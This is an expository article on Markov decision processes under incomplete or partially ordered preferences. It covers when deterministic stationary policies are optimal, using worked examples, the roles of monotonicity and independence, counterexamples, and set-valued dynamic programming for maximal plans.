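# Markov decision processes with partially ordered preferences: when optimal deterministic stationary policies exist

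## Decision processes, policies and incomplete preferences

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of one agent acting step by step. At each step, the agent observes the state of the world and picks an action. The world then moves to its next state with known probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Applications include stock control, reservoir management and machine learning. In *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, Puterman and Chan (2022) trace the model's name to mathematician Richard Bellman's 1957 book and credit David Blackwell with a rigorous 1962 analysis of the case with finitely many states and actions.

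In a textbook Markov decision process, each step gives a numerical reward, and the agent wants the largest total. Some deterministic stationary policy, which fixes one action for each state, then does as well as any other policy, including those that use memory, time or randomness. Real preferences are often incomplete. An agent with two aims, or with only a rough sense of how good the outcomes are, may find that neither of two outcomes is at least as good as the other. There may then be no best policy, and a deterministic stationary policy may be worse than a more complex one. The question is which conditions on the preferences ensure that some deterministic stationary policy is still optimal.

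### A process with two states

A finite Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each state, and a transition probability P(s, a, s′) for every move from state s to state s′ under action a. It is useful to specify rewards separately, because the agent's preferences may take some other form.

*Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) gives a small example with two states, only one of which offers a choice of action. The states and actions are abstract, but we can picture a machine that is either working or under repair. When the machine is working, the agent can run it gently or hard. Running it gently gives a reward of 1 and leaves it working, while running it hard gives a reward of 2 and breaks it with probability 1/2. A step under repair gives a reward of 0, and the machine is working again at the next step.

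A policy is a rule for choosing an action at each step. It may use the whole history, the record of states and actions so far, and it may choose at random. The word "Markov" restricts only the environment. Given the machine's current state and the action taken, its next state doesn't depend on past breakdowns, but the agent may still take them into account when choosing an action. Policies differ in the information they use and in whether they randomize, and the machine example can illustrate every kind.

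"Always run the machine hard" is a stationary policy, since the choice depends only on the current state, and it is deterministic, since it involves no chance. "Toss a fair coin whenever the machine works, and run it hard on heads" is stationary but randomized. "Run it hard at the first step and gently ever after" depends on time, because the agent treats a working machine differently at step 0 and at step 5. "Run it hard until it first breaks, then gently forever" depends on history, because the current state and time step don't always determine the action. At the third step, the machine may be working because it has never broken or because it has just been repaired, and the policy prescribes a different action in each case.

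There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Eilon Solan's textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* counts them by multiplying together the number of actions in each state. The machine has two such policies, always gentle and always hard, and a process with ten states and three actions in each would have 59,049. There are infinitely many history-dependent policies, even for the machine.

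### One numerical reward

Since the process never stops, a plain sum of rewards may be infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If no reward exceeds M in size, no discounted total exceeds M/(1 − γ) in size. Discounting suits money, which is worth more now than later. Puterman and Chan also give another interpretation, in which the agent does not discount rewards but the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does.

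Weng sets γ = 1/2. The value of a policy from a state is the expected discounted total reward from that state. For the policy "always hard", W is the value from the working state and R is the value from repair. Repair gives no reward and takes one step, so R = W/2. The value from the working state is W = 2 + ½(½W + ½R), which gives W = 3.2. The values of the other policies can be calculated the same way.

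| Policy | Kind | Value from the working state |
|---|---|---|
| Always hard | stationary, deterministic | 3.20 |
| Hard until the first breakdown, then gentle | history-dependent, deterministic | 3.00 |
| Hard at the first step, then gentle | time-dependent, deterministic | 2.75 |
| Coin toss each time | stationary, randomized | 2.67 |
| Always gentle | stationary, deterministic | 2.00 |

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the standard theorem that with finitely many states and actions, one numerical reward and a discount factor below 1, some deterministic stationary policy is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. The comparison includes policies that depend on history or time, or that choose actions at random.

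The proof runs through the Bellman equation, which asks for a value v(s) for each state such that

v(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for the move. In words, the value of a state is what the agent gets by acting once as well as possible and then collecting the discounted value of wherever that leads. For the machine, try v(working) = 3.2 and v(repair) = 1.6. Running gently gives 1 + ½ · 3.2 = 2.6, running hard gives 2 + ½(½ · 3.2 + ½ · 1.6) = 3.2, and the larger of these is the 3.2 that went in.

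The right-hand side of the Bellman equation defines an operation that takes a list of values, one number per state, and returns a new list. Raising the input values never lowers the output values, because probabilities are not negative. If two lists differ by at most d in every state, the new lists differ by at most γd, because the operation uses the old values only after averaging and discounting them. Repeating the operation therefore brings any two lists closer together. It leaves exactly one list, v*, unchanged, and v* is the equation's only solution.

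Since there are finitely many actions, the agent can choose one in each state that attains the maximum when next states are valued by v*. These choices define a deterministic stationary policy. Following it for one step and then receiving the v* value of the next state gives v* again. By the same contraction argument, applied to this single policy, the only list of values with that property is the policy's own, so the policy's value is v*.

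No policy can have a value above v*, even if it randomizes and depends on the whole history. Suppose such a policy is followed for one step, after any history, and v* is then collected from the next state. The best action gives v* of the current state, and randomizing gives an average over actions, which cannot exceed the best. One step of the policy followed by v* is therefore worth at most v*, and by repetition the same holds for any number of steps. As the number of steps grows, the discounted value of the final v* tends to zero, so the total tends to the policy's own value and the bound still holds.

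The argument is short because discounted numerical values have three convenient properties. Any two numbers can be compared, so a best action exists. Averaging preserves their order, a property that decision theorists call independence when they require it of preferences. Discounting also makes the distant future matter little. An agent's preferences need not have any of these properties.

Because the process never ends, the future looks the same from the working state at step 0 and at step 100. Solan's chapter has an example that shows how a fixed end changes the best plan. In the first state, action D gives a reward of 5 and changes nothing, while action U gives 10 and moves the agent to a second state that gives 2 at every step from then on. If the process stops after T steps, the best plan is to play D until the last step and then U, for an average of 5 + 5/T per step. Always playing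 D averages 5, and playing U at once averages 2 + 8/T, so for any T above 1 the agent does better by letting its action depend on the step number. This advantage disappears if the process is endless and rewards are discounted. The value of playing D for t steps and then U is then a weighted average of the two deterministic stationary policies' values, with weights 1 − γᵗ and γᵗ, so it cannot exceed the better of them. Always playing D is better if γ is above 5/8, and playing U at once is better if γ is below it.

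### Rankings with gaps

Weng uses the two-state example to show how strongly the ranking of policies depends on the exact rewards. Suppose the agent knows only that running hard earns a higher reward than running gently, which earns a higher reward than repair. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit that description, and so do 10, 9 and 0. "Always hard" is the better policy under the first set, but under the second it is worth 16 and "always gentle" is worth 18. With repair at 0 and the other rewards positive, "always hard" is better exactly when its reward is more than 1.25 times the gentle one. An agent who knows only the order of the rewards, and who accepts only comparisons that hold for every set of numbers in that order, therefore cannot rank the two policies.

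The usual tool for such cases is a preorder. A relation ≽, where a ≽ b means "a is at least as good as b", is a preorder if everything is at least as good as itself and if a ≽ b and b ≽ c together imply a ≽ c. Jonsson (2022) uses such preorders in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*. A preorder need not rank every pair, and one that does is called complete.

If a ≽ b holds and b ≽ a does not, then a is strictly better than b. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them. If neither holds, a and b are incomparable. Incomparability differs from indifference because a small improvement to a may leave it incomparable to b, whereas under indifference anything strictly better than a is also strictly better than b.

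For example, suppose each outcome is a pair of numbers, one for each of two objectives. In the Pareto order, one pair is at least as good as another when it is at least as high on both objectives. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are therefore incomparable. The pair (1.1, 0) is strictly better than (1, 0), but it is still incomparable to (0, 1).

A policy is optimal if it is at least as good as every permitted alternative, and maximal if no permitted alternative is strictly better. Every optimal policy is maximal. If the preorder is complete, every maximal policy is also optimal, because a policy that is not at least as good as some alternative must be strictly worse than it. Without completeness, a maximal policy may not be optimal, even in a problem with only one decision.

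*Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives an example with a starting state, a terminal state and two actions, with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under the Pareto order on expected rewards, both deterministic policies are maximal, since neither is strictly better than the other, but neither is optimal, since neither is at least as good as the other. A policy that takes the first action with probability k has expected reward (k, 1 − k). Two such vectors with different k are incomparable, because the one with the larger first component has the smaller second component. So every policy is maximal and none is optimal, even when randomized policies are allowed. Jonsson describes a process with undiscounted rewards in which the same is true under overtaking, a comparison of running totals.

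A rule for trading off the objectives makes the two actions comparable. Rodriguez-Soto scores a vector (x, y) by x + sin y, which gives the first action 1 and the second about 0.84. Every mixture of the two scores at most 1, so the first action is optimal. Whether an agent has such a rule depends on its preferences, not on the decision process.

However, incompleteness alone need not rule out an optimal policy. Even with one numerical reward, the standard theorem compares policies state by state, which is itself a partial order. Suppose there are two states with no transitions between them, each with one action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0, and let γ be 1/2. A policy that chooses the better action only in the first state has values (2, 0), and one that does so only in the second has (0, 2), so the two are incomparable. But choosing the better action in both states gives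 (2, 2), which is at least as high as any other policy's values in both states. Choices in different states can be combined freely, so one policy can attain the best value from every state. In Rodriguez-Soto's example, by contrast, a single choice determines both coordinates, and no policy gets (1, 1).

### Best from one state, best from every state

Whether a policy is optimal can depend on where the process starts. Grand-Clément calls a policy optimal if it is best for a given distribution over starting states, and uniformly optimal if it is best for every such distribution. Uniform optimality is stronger because an optimal policy can prescribe bad actions in states the agent never reaches. In Solan's process, an agent who starts in the second state stays there, so every policy is optimal from that state, including those that prescribe the wrong action in the first.

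With one discounted reward, the gap causes no problem because a uniformly optimal policy exists. If the process can start in every state with positive probability, any optimal policy is uniformly optimal. Its overall value is a sum, with positive weights, of its values from each starting state. None of these values can exceed v* at that state, so the sum reaches its maximum only if all of them equal v*.

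In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) require an optimal policy to be best from every history that can arise in the process, including those that contain an unlucky draw or a mistake by the agent.

When preferences are not simply a matter of expected reward, the best policy from one state can conflict with the best policy from another. Another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples has two decision states and no discounting. In the first state, the agent has no choice. It receives a reward of (1, 0) and moves to the second, where it chooses a reward of either (2, 20) or (3, 1) and the process ends. The agent wants its total reward to be close to (3.5, 20), and scores a total of (x, y) as −max(|3.5 − x|, |20 − y|/19).

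Starting from the first state, option (2, 20) gives a total of (3, 20) with score −0.5, and option (3, 1) gives (4, 1) with score −1, so (2, 20) is better. Starting from the second state, the totals are the options themselves, with scores −1.5 and −1, so (3, 1) is better. A deterministic stationary policy must fix one choice for the second state, and neither choice is best from both starting states.

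Randomization does not remove the conflict. If the agent applies the score to expected totals, the optimal probability of picking (2, 20) is 3/4 when it starts in the first state, with score −0.25, and 1/4 when it starts in the second, with score −0.75. No stationary policy is optimal for both starts. A policy that depends on the time step can be, because an agent in the second state at step 0 must have started there, while one in that state at step 1 came from the first. The conflict arises because putting the same reward (1, 0) before both options reverses their order. Missing comparisons are not the cause, since this ranking is complete.

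### What the preference ranks

So far, "preference" has meant either a ranking of vectors or a ranking of numbers. A policy and a starting state determine the probability of everything that can happen, and the agent's preference may depend on that whole distribution or on a summary of it. Four choices of what to rank recur in the literature.

- A lottery over histories gives the probability of each complete record of states and actions. Colaço Carr and colleagues rank these, for processes of fixed length. It is the most detailed object of the four.
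- A reward vector gives the expected total of each of several rewards. It drops both the timing of the rewards and their spread.
- A reward stream gives the expected reward at each step, as an infinite sequence. Jonsson ranks these. A stream keeps the timing and drops the risk: under his axioms a sure reward of 2 loses to an even chance of 1 or 4, because the average of 1 and 4 is 2.5.
- A distribution of outcomes gives the probability of each possible total, or of each possible final result. It keeps the risk and usually drops the timing.

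Whether a deterministic policy is good enough can depend on whether the agent scores the expected vector or each outcome. In the single decision between (1, 0) and (0, 1), an agent that cares about whichever objective fares worse scores a vector by its smaller entry. If it scores the expected vector, a fair coin gives (½, ½) and a score of ½, while each deterministic policy scores 0, so randomizing is strictly better. If it scores each outcome and then averages the scores, every policy scores 0 because the outcome is always (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a deterministic policy is as good as any. Rodriguez-Soto suggests when each way of scoring is appropriate. A commuter who drives the same route every day can reasonably care about the average over many trips, but a patient who will have one course of treatment has only the single outcome to care about.

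## Problems with a fixed number of steps

When a process stops after a known number of steps, an agent can look for the best plan by backward induction, which settles the last choice first. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) describes a person who can take scones now, or wait and then choose between cake and ice cream. If the person prefers ice cream to cake, they rule out every plan that ends in cake and compare only ice cream and scones. This takes two comparisons and doesn't require assigning numbers to the options.

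When earlier rewards and chance events also affect the outcome, a later option that looks worse by itself might combine better with them. Discarding that option early could then make the whole plan worse.

Mitten (1974), in *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, worked out when an agent with a ranking but no numerical objective can safely drop options. Dynamic programming solves short problems first and reuses their answers in longer ones. Mitten gave conditions on the ranking under which this method still yields an optimal sequence of decisions. He pictured a dialogue in which a computer presents the alternatives at one stage, the decision maker picks the best, and the computer moves on to the next stage. He had in mind public projects and running large facilities, where a simple measure of cost or benefit is inadequate.

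### Monotonicity

This kind of argument mainly requires monotonicity, which means that if one continuation is at least as good as another, then taking an action and following the first must be at least as good as taking the same action and following the second. In *Elements of sequential decision processes*, Denardo (1966) states this condition for numerical returns, where a higher return from future states cannot lower the present return. He proves that every sequential decision process of this kind has a policy that is optimal from all states at once.

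Discounted expected rewards are monotone, unlike the ranking of the agent who wanted a total reward close to (3.5, 20). Putting (1, 0) before both options reversed that agent's ranking of them.

Monotonicity can also fail unnoticed. Kao (1976), in *A Preference Order Dynamic Program for Stochastic Assembly Line Balancing*, applied Mitten's method to an assembly line, where a planner must group tasks with random durations into as few stations as possible. Some tasks must come before others, and each station must finish its work within a fixed cycle time with at least a given probability. Sniedovich (1981), in *Analysis of a Preference Order Assembly Line Problem*, showed that Kao's procedure does not satisfy monotonicity in general, so its solutions may not be optimal. Sniedovich also found a class of problems for which the procedure gives optimal solutions, but for those problems an ordinary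 dynamic program can replace the preference-order model.

An invented line with three tasks shows how ranking half-built lines can mislead. Each station must finish within the 10-minute cycle time with probability at least 0.9. Task X always takes 9 minutes. Task Y takes 2 minutes with probability 0.95 and 11 minutes otherwise. Task Z always takes 2 minutes and must come after both. X and Y need separate stations but can go in either order.

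Suppose the planner ranks the two half-built lines by the probability that the last station finishes in time. Putting X last is better, with probability 1 against 0.95. But Z then needs a third station, because 9 + 2 is more than 10. If Y is last, Z fits in beside it, and the station still finishes in time with probability 0.95. The planner has discarded the line that needs only two stations. (This planner builds from the front, so the half-built line plays the part that the continuation plays in backward induction.)

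Kao also proposed a procedure for a stochastic version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the best tour of a set of cities. *Analysis of a Preference Order Traveling Salesman Problem* traces a flaw in the procedure to a "myopic" interpretation of monotonicity, but still recommends it as a heuristic. For the assembly line, *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Stochastic Assembly Line Balancing* modifies Kao's approach and offers two algorithms, each optimal under a mild condition. However, according to *Multicriteria Finite Dynamic Programming*, conditions that ensure monotonicity are fairly restrictive in practice.

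### Independence

Mitten's decision maker needs a ranking of partial plans for each state. Colaço Carr and colleagues start instead from a single ranking of lotteries over complete histories. This seems easier to obtain, since people who give feedback usually compare whole histories or stretches of them. Their model, the Direct Preference Process, has finitely many observations and actions and a fixed number of steps T. The next observation may depend on the whole history so far. A Markov decision process with a fixed number of steps is the special case in which the agent observes the state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action.

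With a single ranking, monotonicity follows from independence. Write αA + (1 − α)C for the lottery that gives A with probability α and C otherwise, and A ≼ B for "B is at least as good as A". One-way independence, which Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency, requires that for every C and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

if A ≼ B, then αA + (1 − α)C ≼ αB + (1 − α)C.

Full independence also requires the converse, so A ≼ B holds exactly when the mixtures are ranked in the same order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares it to a cancellation law, which lets an agent remove whatever two lotteries share. An agent with only one-way independence can add a shared part but can't always remove it. If its ranking is complete, mixing may turn a strict preference into indifference but can't reverse it.

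Monotonicity is relevant because an action leads to a mixture of lotteries over complete histories, one for each possible next observation, weighted by the probability of that observation. When the agent improves its plan after one observation and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, the lotteries for the other observations make up the shared part C.

### The theorem and its proof

Let D^π(h) be the lottery over complete histories when history h has already happened and the agent follows policy π from then on. Let D^π(h, a) be the corresponding lottery when the agent first takes action a after h and then follows π. The complete histories in both lotteries include h, so the agent's ranking may depend on the past. A history is attainable if it has positive probability under some policy.

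Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists if the ranking is a complete preorder with one-way independence on lotteries over attainable complete histories. Here, optimal means best after every attainable history. Under the same assumption, a policy π is optimal if the agent never gains by changing one action and then going back to π, that is, if D^π(h, a) ≼ D^π(h) for every action a and every attainable history h with steps remaining.

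The proof uses a lemma about mixtures. If A₁ ≼ B₁, A₂ ≼ B₂, ..., Aₙ ≼ Bₙ, then any mixture of the A's is ≼ the mixture of the B's with the same weights. To prove this, we replace each A by the corresponding B, one at a time. By one-way independence, each new mixture is at least as good as the one before it, so by transitivity the last is at least as good as the first. In particular, if B is at least as good as each of several lotteries, it is at least as good as every mixture of them.

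We build the policy π backwards from the last step. After each history with one step left, every action gives a lottery over complete histories. There are finitely many actions and the ranking is complete, so some action's lottery is at least as good as all the others. This is the first use of completeness. The policy π takes one such action. We then go back one step and compare actions again, assuming that the agent will follow π afterwards. Repeating this back to the start gives a deterministic policy that passes the one-step test.

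We still need to show that passing the test is enough. Let π′ be any other policy, possibly randomized. When no steps are left, both policies give the same completed history with certainty. Suppose that π is at least as good as π′ after every attainable history of length t + 1, and let h be an attainable history of length t. Let π′(a | h) be the probability that π′ takes action a, and ρ(o | h, a) the probability that observation o follows.

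1. D^π′(h) = Σₐ π′(a | h) Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) D^π′(h, a, o). This line splits the lottery by the next action and observation.
2. The right-hand side is ≼ Σₐ π′(a | h) Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) D^π(h, a, o). After each next observation π is at least as good as π′, and the lemma carries this over to the mixture.
3. The new mixture equals Σₐ π′(a | h) D^π(h, a), by the definition of D^π(h, a).
4. That is ≼ D^π(h, a\*), where a\* is an action whose lottery is at least as good as every other action's. The lemma applies again, and **the existence of a\* is the second use of completeness.**
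5. Finally, D^π(h, a\*) ≼ D^π(h), by the one-step test.

So π is also at least as good as π′ after h, and the same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start. Line 4 is also why randomizing can't help. Choosing an action at random gives a mixture of the actions' lotteries, and the best action is at least as good as any such mixture.

The second use of completeness is avoidable. The one-step test already gives D^π(h, a) ≼ D^π(h) for each action, so the lemma leads from line 3 directly to D^π(h). A policy that passes the test is therefore optimal even if the ranking is incomplete. Without completeness, however, such a policy may not exist.

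Huntley and Troffaes study a related question for agents whose choices need not be based on probabilities or even on a ranking. They ask when the plans such an agent selects at the start agree exactly with those it would select afresh in each later part of the problem. Apart from a technical condition, this agreement requires a complete preorder and a property much like independence. Backward induction can find the plans selected at the start under weaker conditions, which do not include completeness.

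### A complete ranking with no optimal policy

Completeness alone is not enough. Colaço Carr and colleagues give a counterexample with two observations, two actions and two steps. We can picture the observations as a green and a red light, and the actions as pressing a button or leaving it alone. The light starts green. After each step, it is green or red with equal probability, whatever the agent does.

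The agent gives each lottery a score and prefers higher scores, so its ranking is a complete preorder. If a lottery is certain to begin with a green light, no button press, and another green light, its score is the expected number of presses. Otherwise, its score is minus the expected number of presses.

At the start, no policy can guarantee the special opening, because the light may turn red. Presses therefore count against every policy, and the best score is 0, for never pressing. After the special opening, one action remains. Pressing scores 1 and not pressing scores 0, so a policy that is best from here on must press. But a policy that is best from the start must not press here. No policy is best both from the start and after the special opening, so none is optimal.

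The ranking breaks one-way independence. Suppose two complete histories have the special opening, but only the first ends with a press. The first scores 1 and the second scores 0, so the first is better. If we mix each of them, half and half, with a history in which the light turns red after the first step and the agent never presses, the scores become −1/2 and 0 respectively, so the order reverses.

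Without independence, an agent may have no best policy even when it makes only one decision. Suppose an agent with two actions scores a policy by the probability p of taking the first action, except that p = 1 scores 0. For any p below 1, a slightly higher p is better, so no policy is best. One-way independence would rule this out, because both pure actions score 0 and, by the lemma, no mixture of them could be strictly better than either.

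### Unacceptable risk

The theorem covers some preferences that no reward function can express. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries agrees with expected reward exactly when it is a complete preorder with full independence and continuity. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B.

Colaço Carr and colleagues give an example in which both of these extra properties fail. Let E be a set of complete histories that count as disasters, let u assign each history a number, and let β be a constant below all these numbers. A lottery's score is its expected u if it has no chance of disaster, and βeᵖ if it has a probability p > 0 of disaster. For this to describe an aversion to risk, β must be negative, because with a positive β the score would rise with p and the agent would prefer a likely disaster to an unlikely one.

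With a negative β, any safe lottery is better than any risky one, and risky lotteries are ranked only by their chance of disaster, with lower being better. Suppose β is −1 and two safe histories are worth 1 and 2. Mixing either history with a 10% chance of disaster gives a lottery that scores −e^0.1, or about −1.11. The agent prefers the history worth 2 to the history worth 1 but is indifferent between the two mixtures, so full independence fails. Continuity also fails, because the history worth 1 ranks between a disaster and the history worth 2, yet any mixture of those two that carries some risk of disaster is worse than the history worth 1.

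One-way independence still holds. If A ≼ B, then A is at least as risky as B, and mixing both with the same C preserves this. If the mixture with A has any risk, the mixture with B is at least as good. If the mixture with A has no risk, then A, B and C are all safe, and mixing preserves the order of expected values of u. So a deterministic optimal policy exists.

Such an agent may be indifferent at the start about a choice that matters to it later. Suppose the first step carries an unavoidable 10% risk, and an agent who comes through safely can then choose between 1 and 2. The two plans are equally good at the start, but once the risk has passed, 2 is better and an optimal policy must choose it. One-way independence allows a preference to appear later like this, but doesn't allow it to reverse an earlier one.

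Shakerinava and colleagues model an infinitely bad outcome differently. Their agent first compares the probability of safety, then uses expected utility to break ties. When two options have the same probability of disaster, and that probability is below 1, this agent still prefers 2 over 1. Its ranking satisfies full independence and violates only continuity.

### How much of the past a policy needs

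The policy the theorem provides may depend on the whole history, even in a Markov decision process. Suppose a light shows red or green with equal probability and then goes blank, after which the agent presses a red or a green button. The agent ranks lotteries by the probability that the button matches the light. This ranking is complete and satisfies full independence and continuity. But the state is "blank" when the agent chooses, so if a policy uses only the state, its choice of button can't depend on the color the light showed.

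Colaço Carr and colleagues ask when an agent can act optimally if it sees only a summary of the history, such as the last k observations and the actions between them. An action is optimal after a history if taking it, and then following an optimal policy, is at least as good as starting with any other action. Under the assumptions of the theorem, the set of optimal actions is the same whichever optimal policy is followed. The condition for a summary to be enough is that whenever attainable histories of equal length share a summary, at least one action is optimal after all of them. In the light example, the condition fails if the summary is only the latest observation, and it holds if the summary includes the last two.

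If the condition holds, the agent can take a shared optimal action each time, and the resulting policy is optimal. Colaço Carr and colleagues also state the converse, that an optimal summary-based policy exists only if the condition holds. The converse is correct for deterministic policies, but for randomized ones it needs full independence. Suppose the agent in the light example regards all lotteries with some chance of a match as equally good, and better than those with none. This ranking is a complete preorder with one-way independence. After either light, the only optimal button is the one of the same color, so no deterministic policy that sees only the state is optimal. Yet tossing a coin at the blank state is optimal, because it gives some chance of a match after either light.

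Checking the condition requires already knowing the optimal actions. Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore give a sufficient condition that is easier to verify. It has two parts, one about the environment and one about the preferences.

The Markov feature assumption concerns the environment. When two attainable histories have the same length and the same summary, each action must give the same probabilities for the next observation after both histories, and each pair of action and observation must lead to the same next summary. In a Markov decision process, using the current state as the summary always satisfies this assumption.

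The part about preferences requires the agent's ranking of lotteries to depend only on how often each action accompanies each summary. This frequency is the weighted average, over all steps, of the probability that the summary and action occur together, with a fixed weight for each step. The ranking of the resulting frequency tables must be a complete preorder with one-way independence. The light example fails the first requirement because always matching and always mismatching give the same frequencies of states and actions, but the agent ranks them very differently.

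When both parts hold, backward induction again shows that some optimal policy uses only the summary and the step number. At a given step, two histories with the same summary allow the same possible frequencies for the remaining steps, so one action can be best for both. The frequencies from the steps already taken are fixed, and one-way independence ensures that the action remains best when they are added to the total. Expected totals of per-step rewards are the special case in which the ranking of tables also has full independence and continuity.

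### Why the deadline matters

When the state of a Markov decision process serves as the summary, the resulting policy is deterministic but not necessarily stationary. The definition of a summary-based policy compares only histories of equal length, so the agent may act differently in the same state at different steps, and it often should when there is a deadline.

Suppose the agent still earns 1 for running the machine gently, but only 1.4 for running it hard. As before, running it hard breaks it with probability 1/2, and a repair takes one step. Rewards are not discounted. With one step left, running it hard is better, by 1.4 to 1. With two steps left, running it gently and then hard earns 2.4, while running it hard immediately earns 1.4 plus an even chance of another 1.4, for an expected total of 2.1. With three steps left, running it gently first is again better, by an expected total of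 3.4 to 3.3.

Running hard always earns 0.4 more than running gently in the current step, but the loss from a breakdown depends on how many steps are left. At the last step, a breakdown loses nothing. With two steps left, it forfeits the final 1.4, an expected loss of 0.7. With three or more steps left, it reduces later earnings by 1, an expected loss of 0.5, so running gently is still better however far away the deadline is. Over three steps, always running gently earns 3, always running hard earns 3.15, and running gently twice and then hard earns 3.4.

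## Plans that nothing beats: what survives without completeness

Without completeness, backward induction may find no action that is at least as good as every other. But a finite set of actions always contains a maximal one, so the agent can aim for a maximal plan instead of an optimal one. A plan that takes a maximal action after each history can still be strictly worse than another plan.

### Good choices that add up badly

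Suppose a fair coin leads to one of two states, and in each the agent chooses among three bundles of two goods: (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The agent ranks expected vectors by the Pareto order. In either state, (1, 1) is incomparable to both alternatives, so taking it is a maximal choice. But taking it in both states gives an expected (1, 1), which is less of both goods than the expected (1.5, 1.5) from taking (3, 0) after heads and (0, 3) after tails.

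An agent that can also randomize within a state would notice the problem there, because an even chance of (3, 0) and (0, 3) beats (1, 1). A small change to the example hides the problem from this agent too. If the choice after heads is between (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the choice after tails is between (1, 0) and (0, 3), then every option in a state, including every mixture, is maximal there. Yet (0, 1) after heads and (1, 0) after tails give (0.5, 0.5), while the other two choices give (1.5, 1.5). Taking (0, 1) over (3, 0) makes sense if a unit of the second good is worth at least three of the first. Taking (1, 0) over (0, 3) makes sense if a unit of the first is worth at least three of the second, so no single exchange rate supports both choices.

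One could deny that the plan worth (1.5, 1.5) is better than a guaranteed (1, 1) by appealing to Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Neither (3, 0) nor (0, 3) is better than (1, 1), so the principle implies that the plan is not better. However, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, for preferences with gaps of this kind, Negative Dominance is inconsistent with independence, given a Pareto condition and a condition on gambles along a single dimension. The agent in the coin example ranks expected vectors, so it satisfies independence and must give up Negative Dominance.

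Francis and Gustafsson discuss a related conflict in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose A and B are incomparable, and a slightly worse version of either is still incomparable to the other. If a coin lands heads, the left box contains A and the right box contains the worse version of B; if it lands tails, the left box contains B and the right box contains the worse version of A. The contents of the two boxes are incomparable in both cases, so a principle that looks at each case separately permits either box. Francis and Gustafsson argue that the agent must prefer the left box because it offers the same chances of better things. Full independence implies the same preference, since improving the right box's lottery one outcome at a time turns it into the left box's lottery.

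### Keeping every maximal option

The difficulty comes from settling on one maximal action too early. Henig (1985), in *Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming with Returns in Partially Ordered Sets*, showed that Bellman's principle of optimality still holds for maximal returns. In its usual form, the principle is that whatever remains of an optimal plan is itself optimal. For maximal returns, the recursion has to keep a set of returns for each state instead of a single value. With a fixed number of steps and additive rewards, the recursion runs as follows.

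1. With no steps left, the set for each state contains only the zero vector.
2. For a given action, pick one return from the set of each possible next state. Average these returns using the transition probabilities and add the action's expected reward. Do this for every combination of picks.
3. Pool the results for all actions, and delete any return that another return in the pool strictly beats.
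4. Record the action and the picks behind each return that is left, then go back one step.

Under full independence, replacing a non-maximal continuation with a better one makes the whole plan strictly better, provided the agent has some chance of reaching that continuation. The deleted continuations therefore belong to no maximal plan, so deleting them is safe. In the first coin example, the recursion passes back all three vectors from each state. They combine into nine plans with six different returns, and the recursion deletes only (1, 1). The other five returns, (3, 0), (2, 0.5), (1.5, 1.5), (0.5, 2) and (0, 3), are maximal among the returns of deterministic plans.

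Henig argues that finding maximal returns takes significantly more effort than finding greatest ones. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, describe a similar algorithm for decision trees and show why the effort grows. If a chance event leads to three decision points with two surviving plans each, the algorithm must form eight combinations. With ten such points, it would have to form 1,024. In another example, the second decision may depend on a chance event with four outcomes and an earlier decision with four actions. That gives 16 situations, so even with two actions there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules for the second decision alone.

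A shorter summary of each set would help, but it can lose necessary information. Kikuti and colleagues consider agents with one utility function and a set of plausible probabilities. Such an agent prefers one strategy to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Kikuti and colleagues ask whether each decision point could pass back only the range of its expected utilities. In a counterexample adapted from Peter Hammond, two of four strategies are strictly worse than the other two, but the ranges of all four overlap. Because the ranges don't include which probability produces which value, they can't be used to tell that one strategy is better under every probability.

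Huntley and Troffaes give exact conditions for a choice rule to allow early deletion. Apart from a technical condition, they require that removing rejected options leaves the choice among the rest unchanged, that an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options are removed, and that a plan acceptable in combination with a fixed alternative for other events is also acceptable on its own. Choosing maximal plans satisfies these conditions, but choosing the plan with the best worst-case expected utility does not. Under the worst-case rule, two risky choices can each rank below a safe choice on their own yet offset each other when combined, because they do badly under different probabilities. De Cooman and Troffaes found the same contrast in control problems with an uncertain gain, where an equation like Bellman's works for maximality but not for the worst-case rule.

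Later work treats the sets as the basic objects. *Vector-valued robust stochastic control* (2024) notes that multi-objective control has no universal definition of a value function, and proves versions of Bellman's principle as order relations between sets. Hamel (2026), in *Two-stage decision making with set relations*, uses such a relation to compare menus from which the agent will choose later. One menu is at least as good as another if, for every option on the second, the first has an option at least as good. The menu {(3, 0), (0, 3)} is therefore better than {(2, 0), (0, 1)}, but incomparable to {(1, 1)}. Adding an option never makes a menu worse under this relation, which economists call a preference for flexibility.

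The set of maximal elements may be too large to be useful. *Discrete dynamic programming with outcomes in random variable structures* (2007) finds the whole set and then looks for smaller subsets to show the decision maker.

### Pruning without monotonicity

The set recursion can still fail if the agent's ranking is not monotone. Carraway, Moskowitz and Morin (1990) address this in *Generalized dynamic programming for multicriteria optimization* by using a separate relation at each state to decide what to delete. *Multicriteria Finite Dynamic Programming* explains that conventional dynamic programming is the special case in which every state uses the overall ranking.

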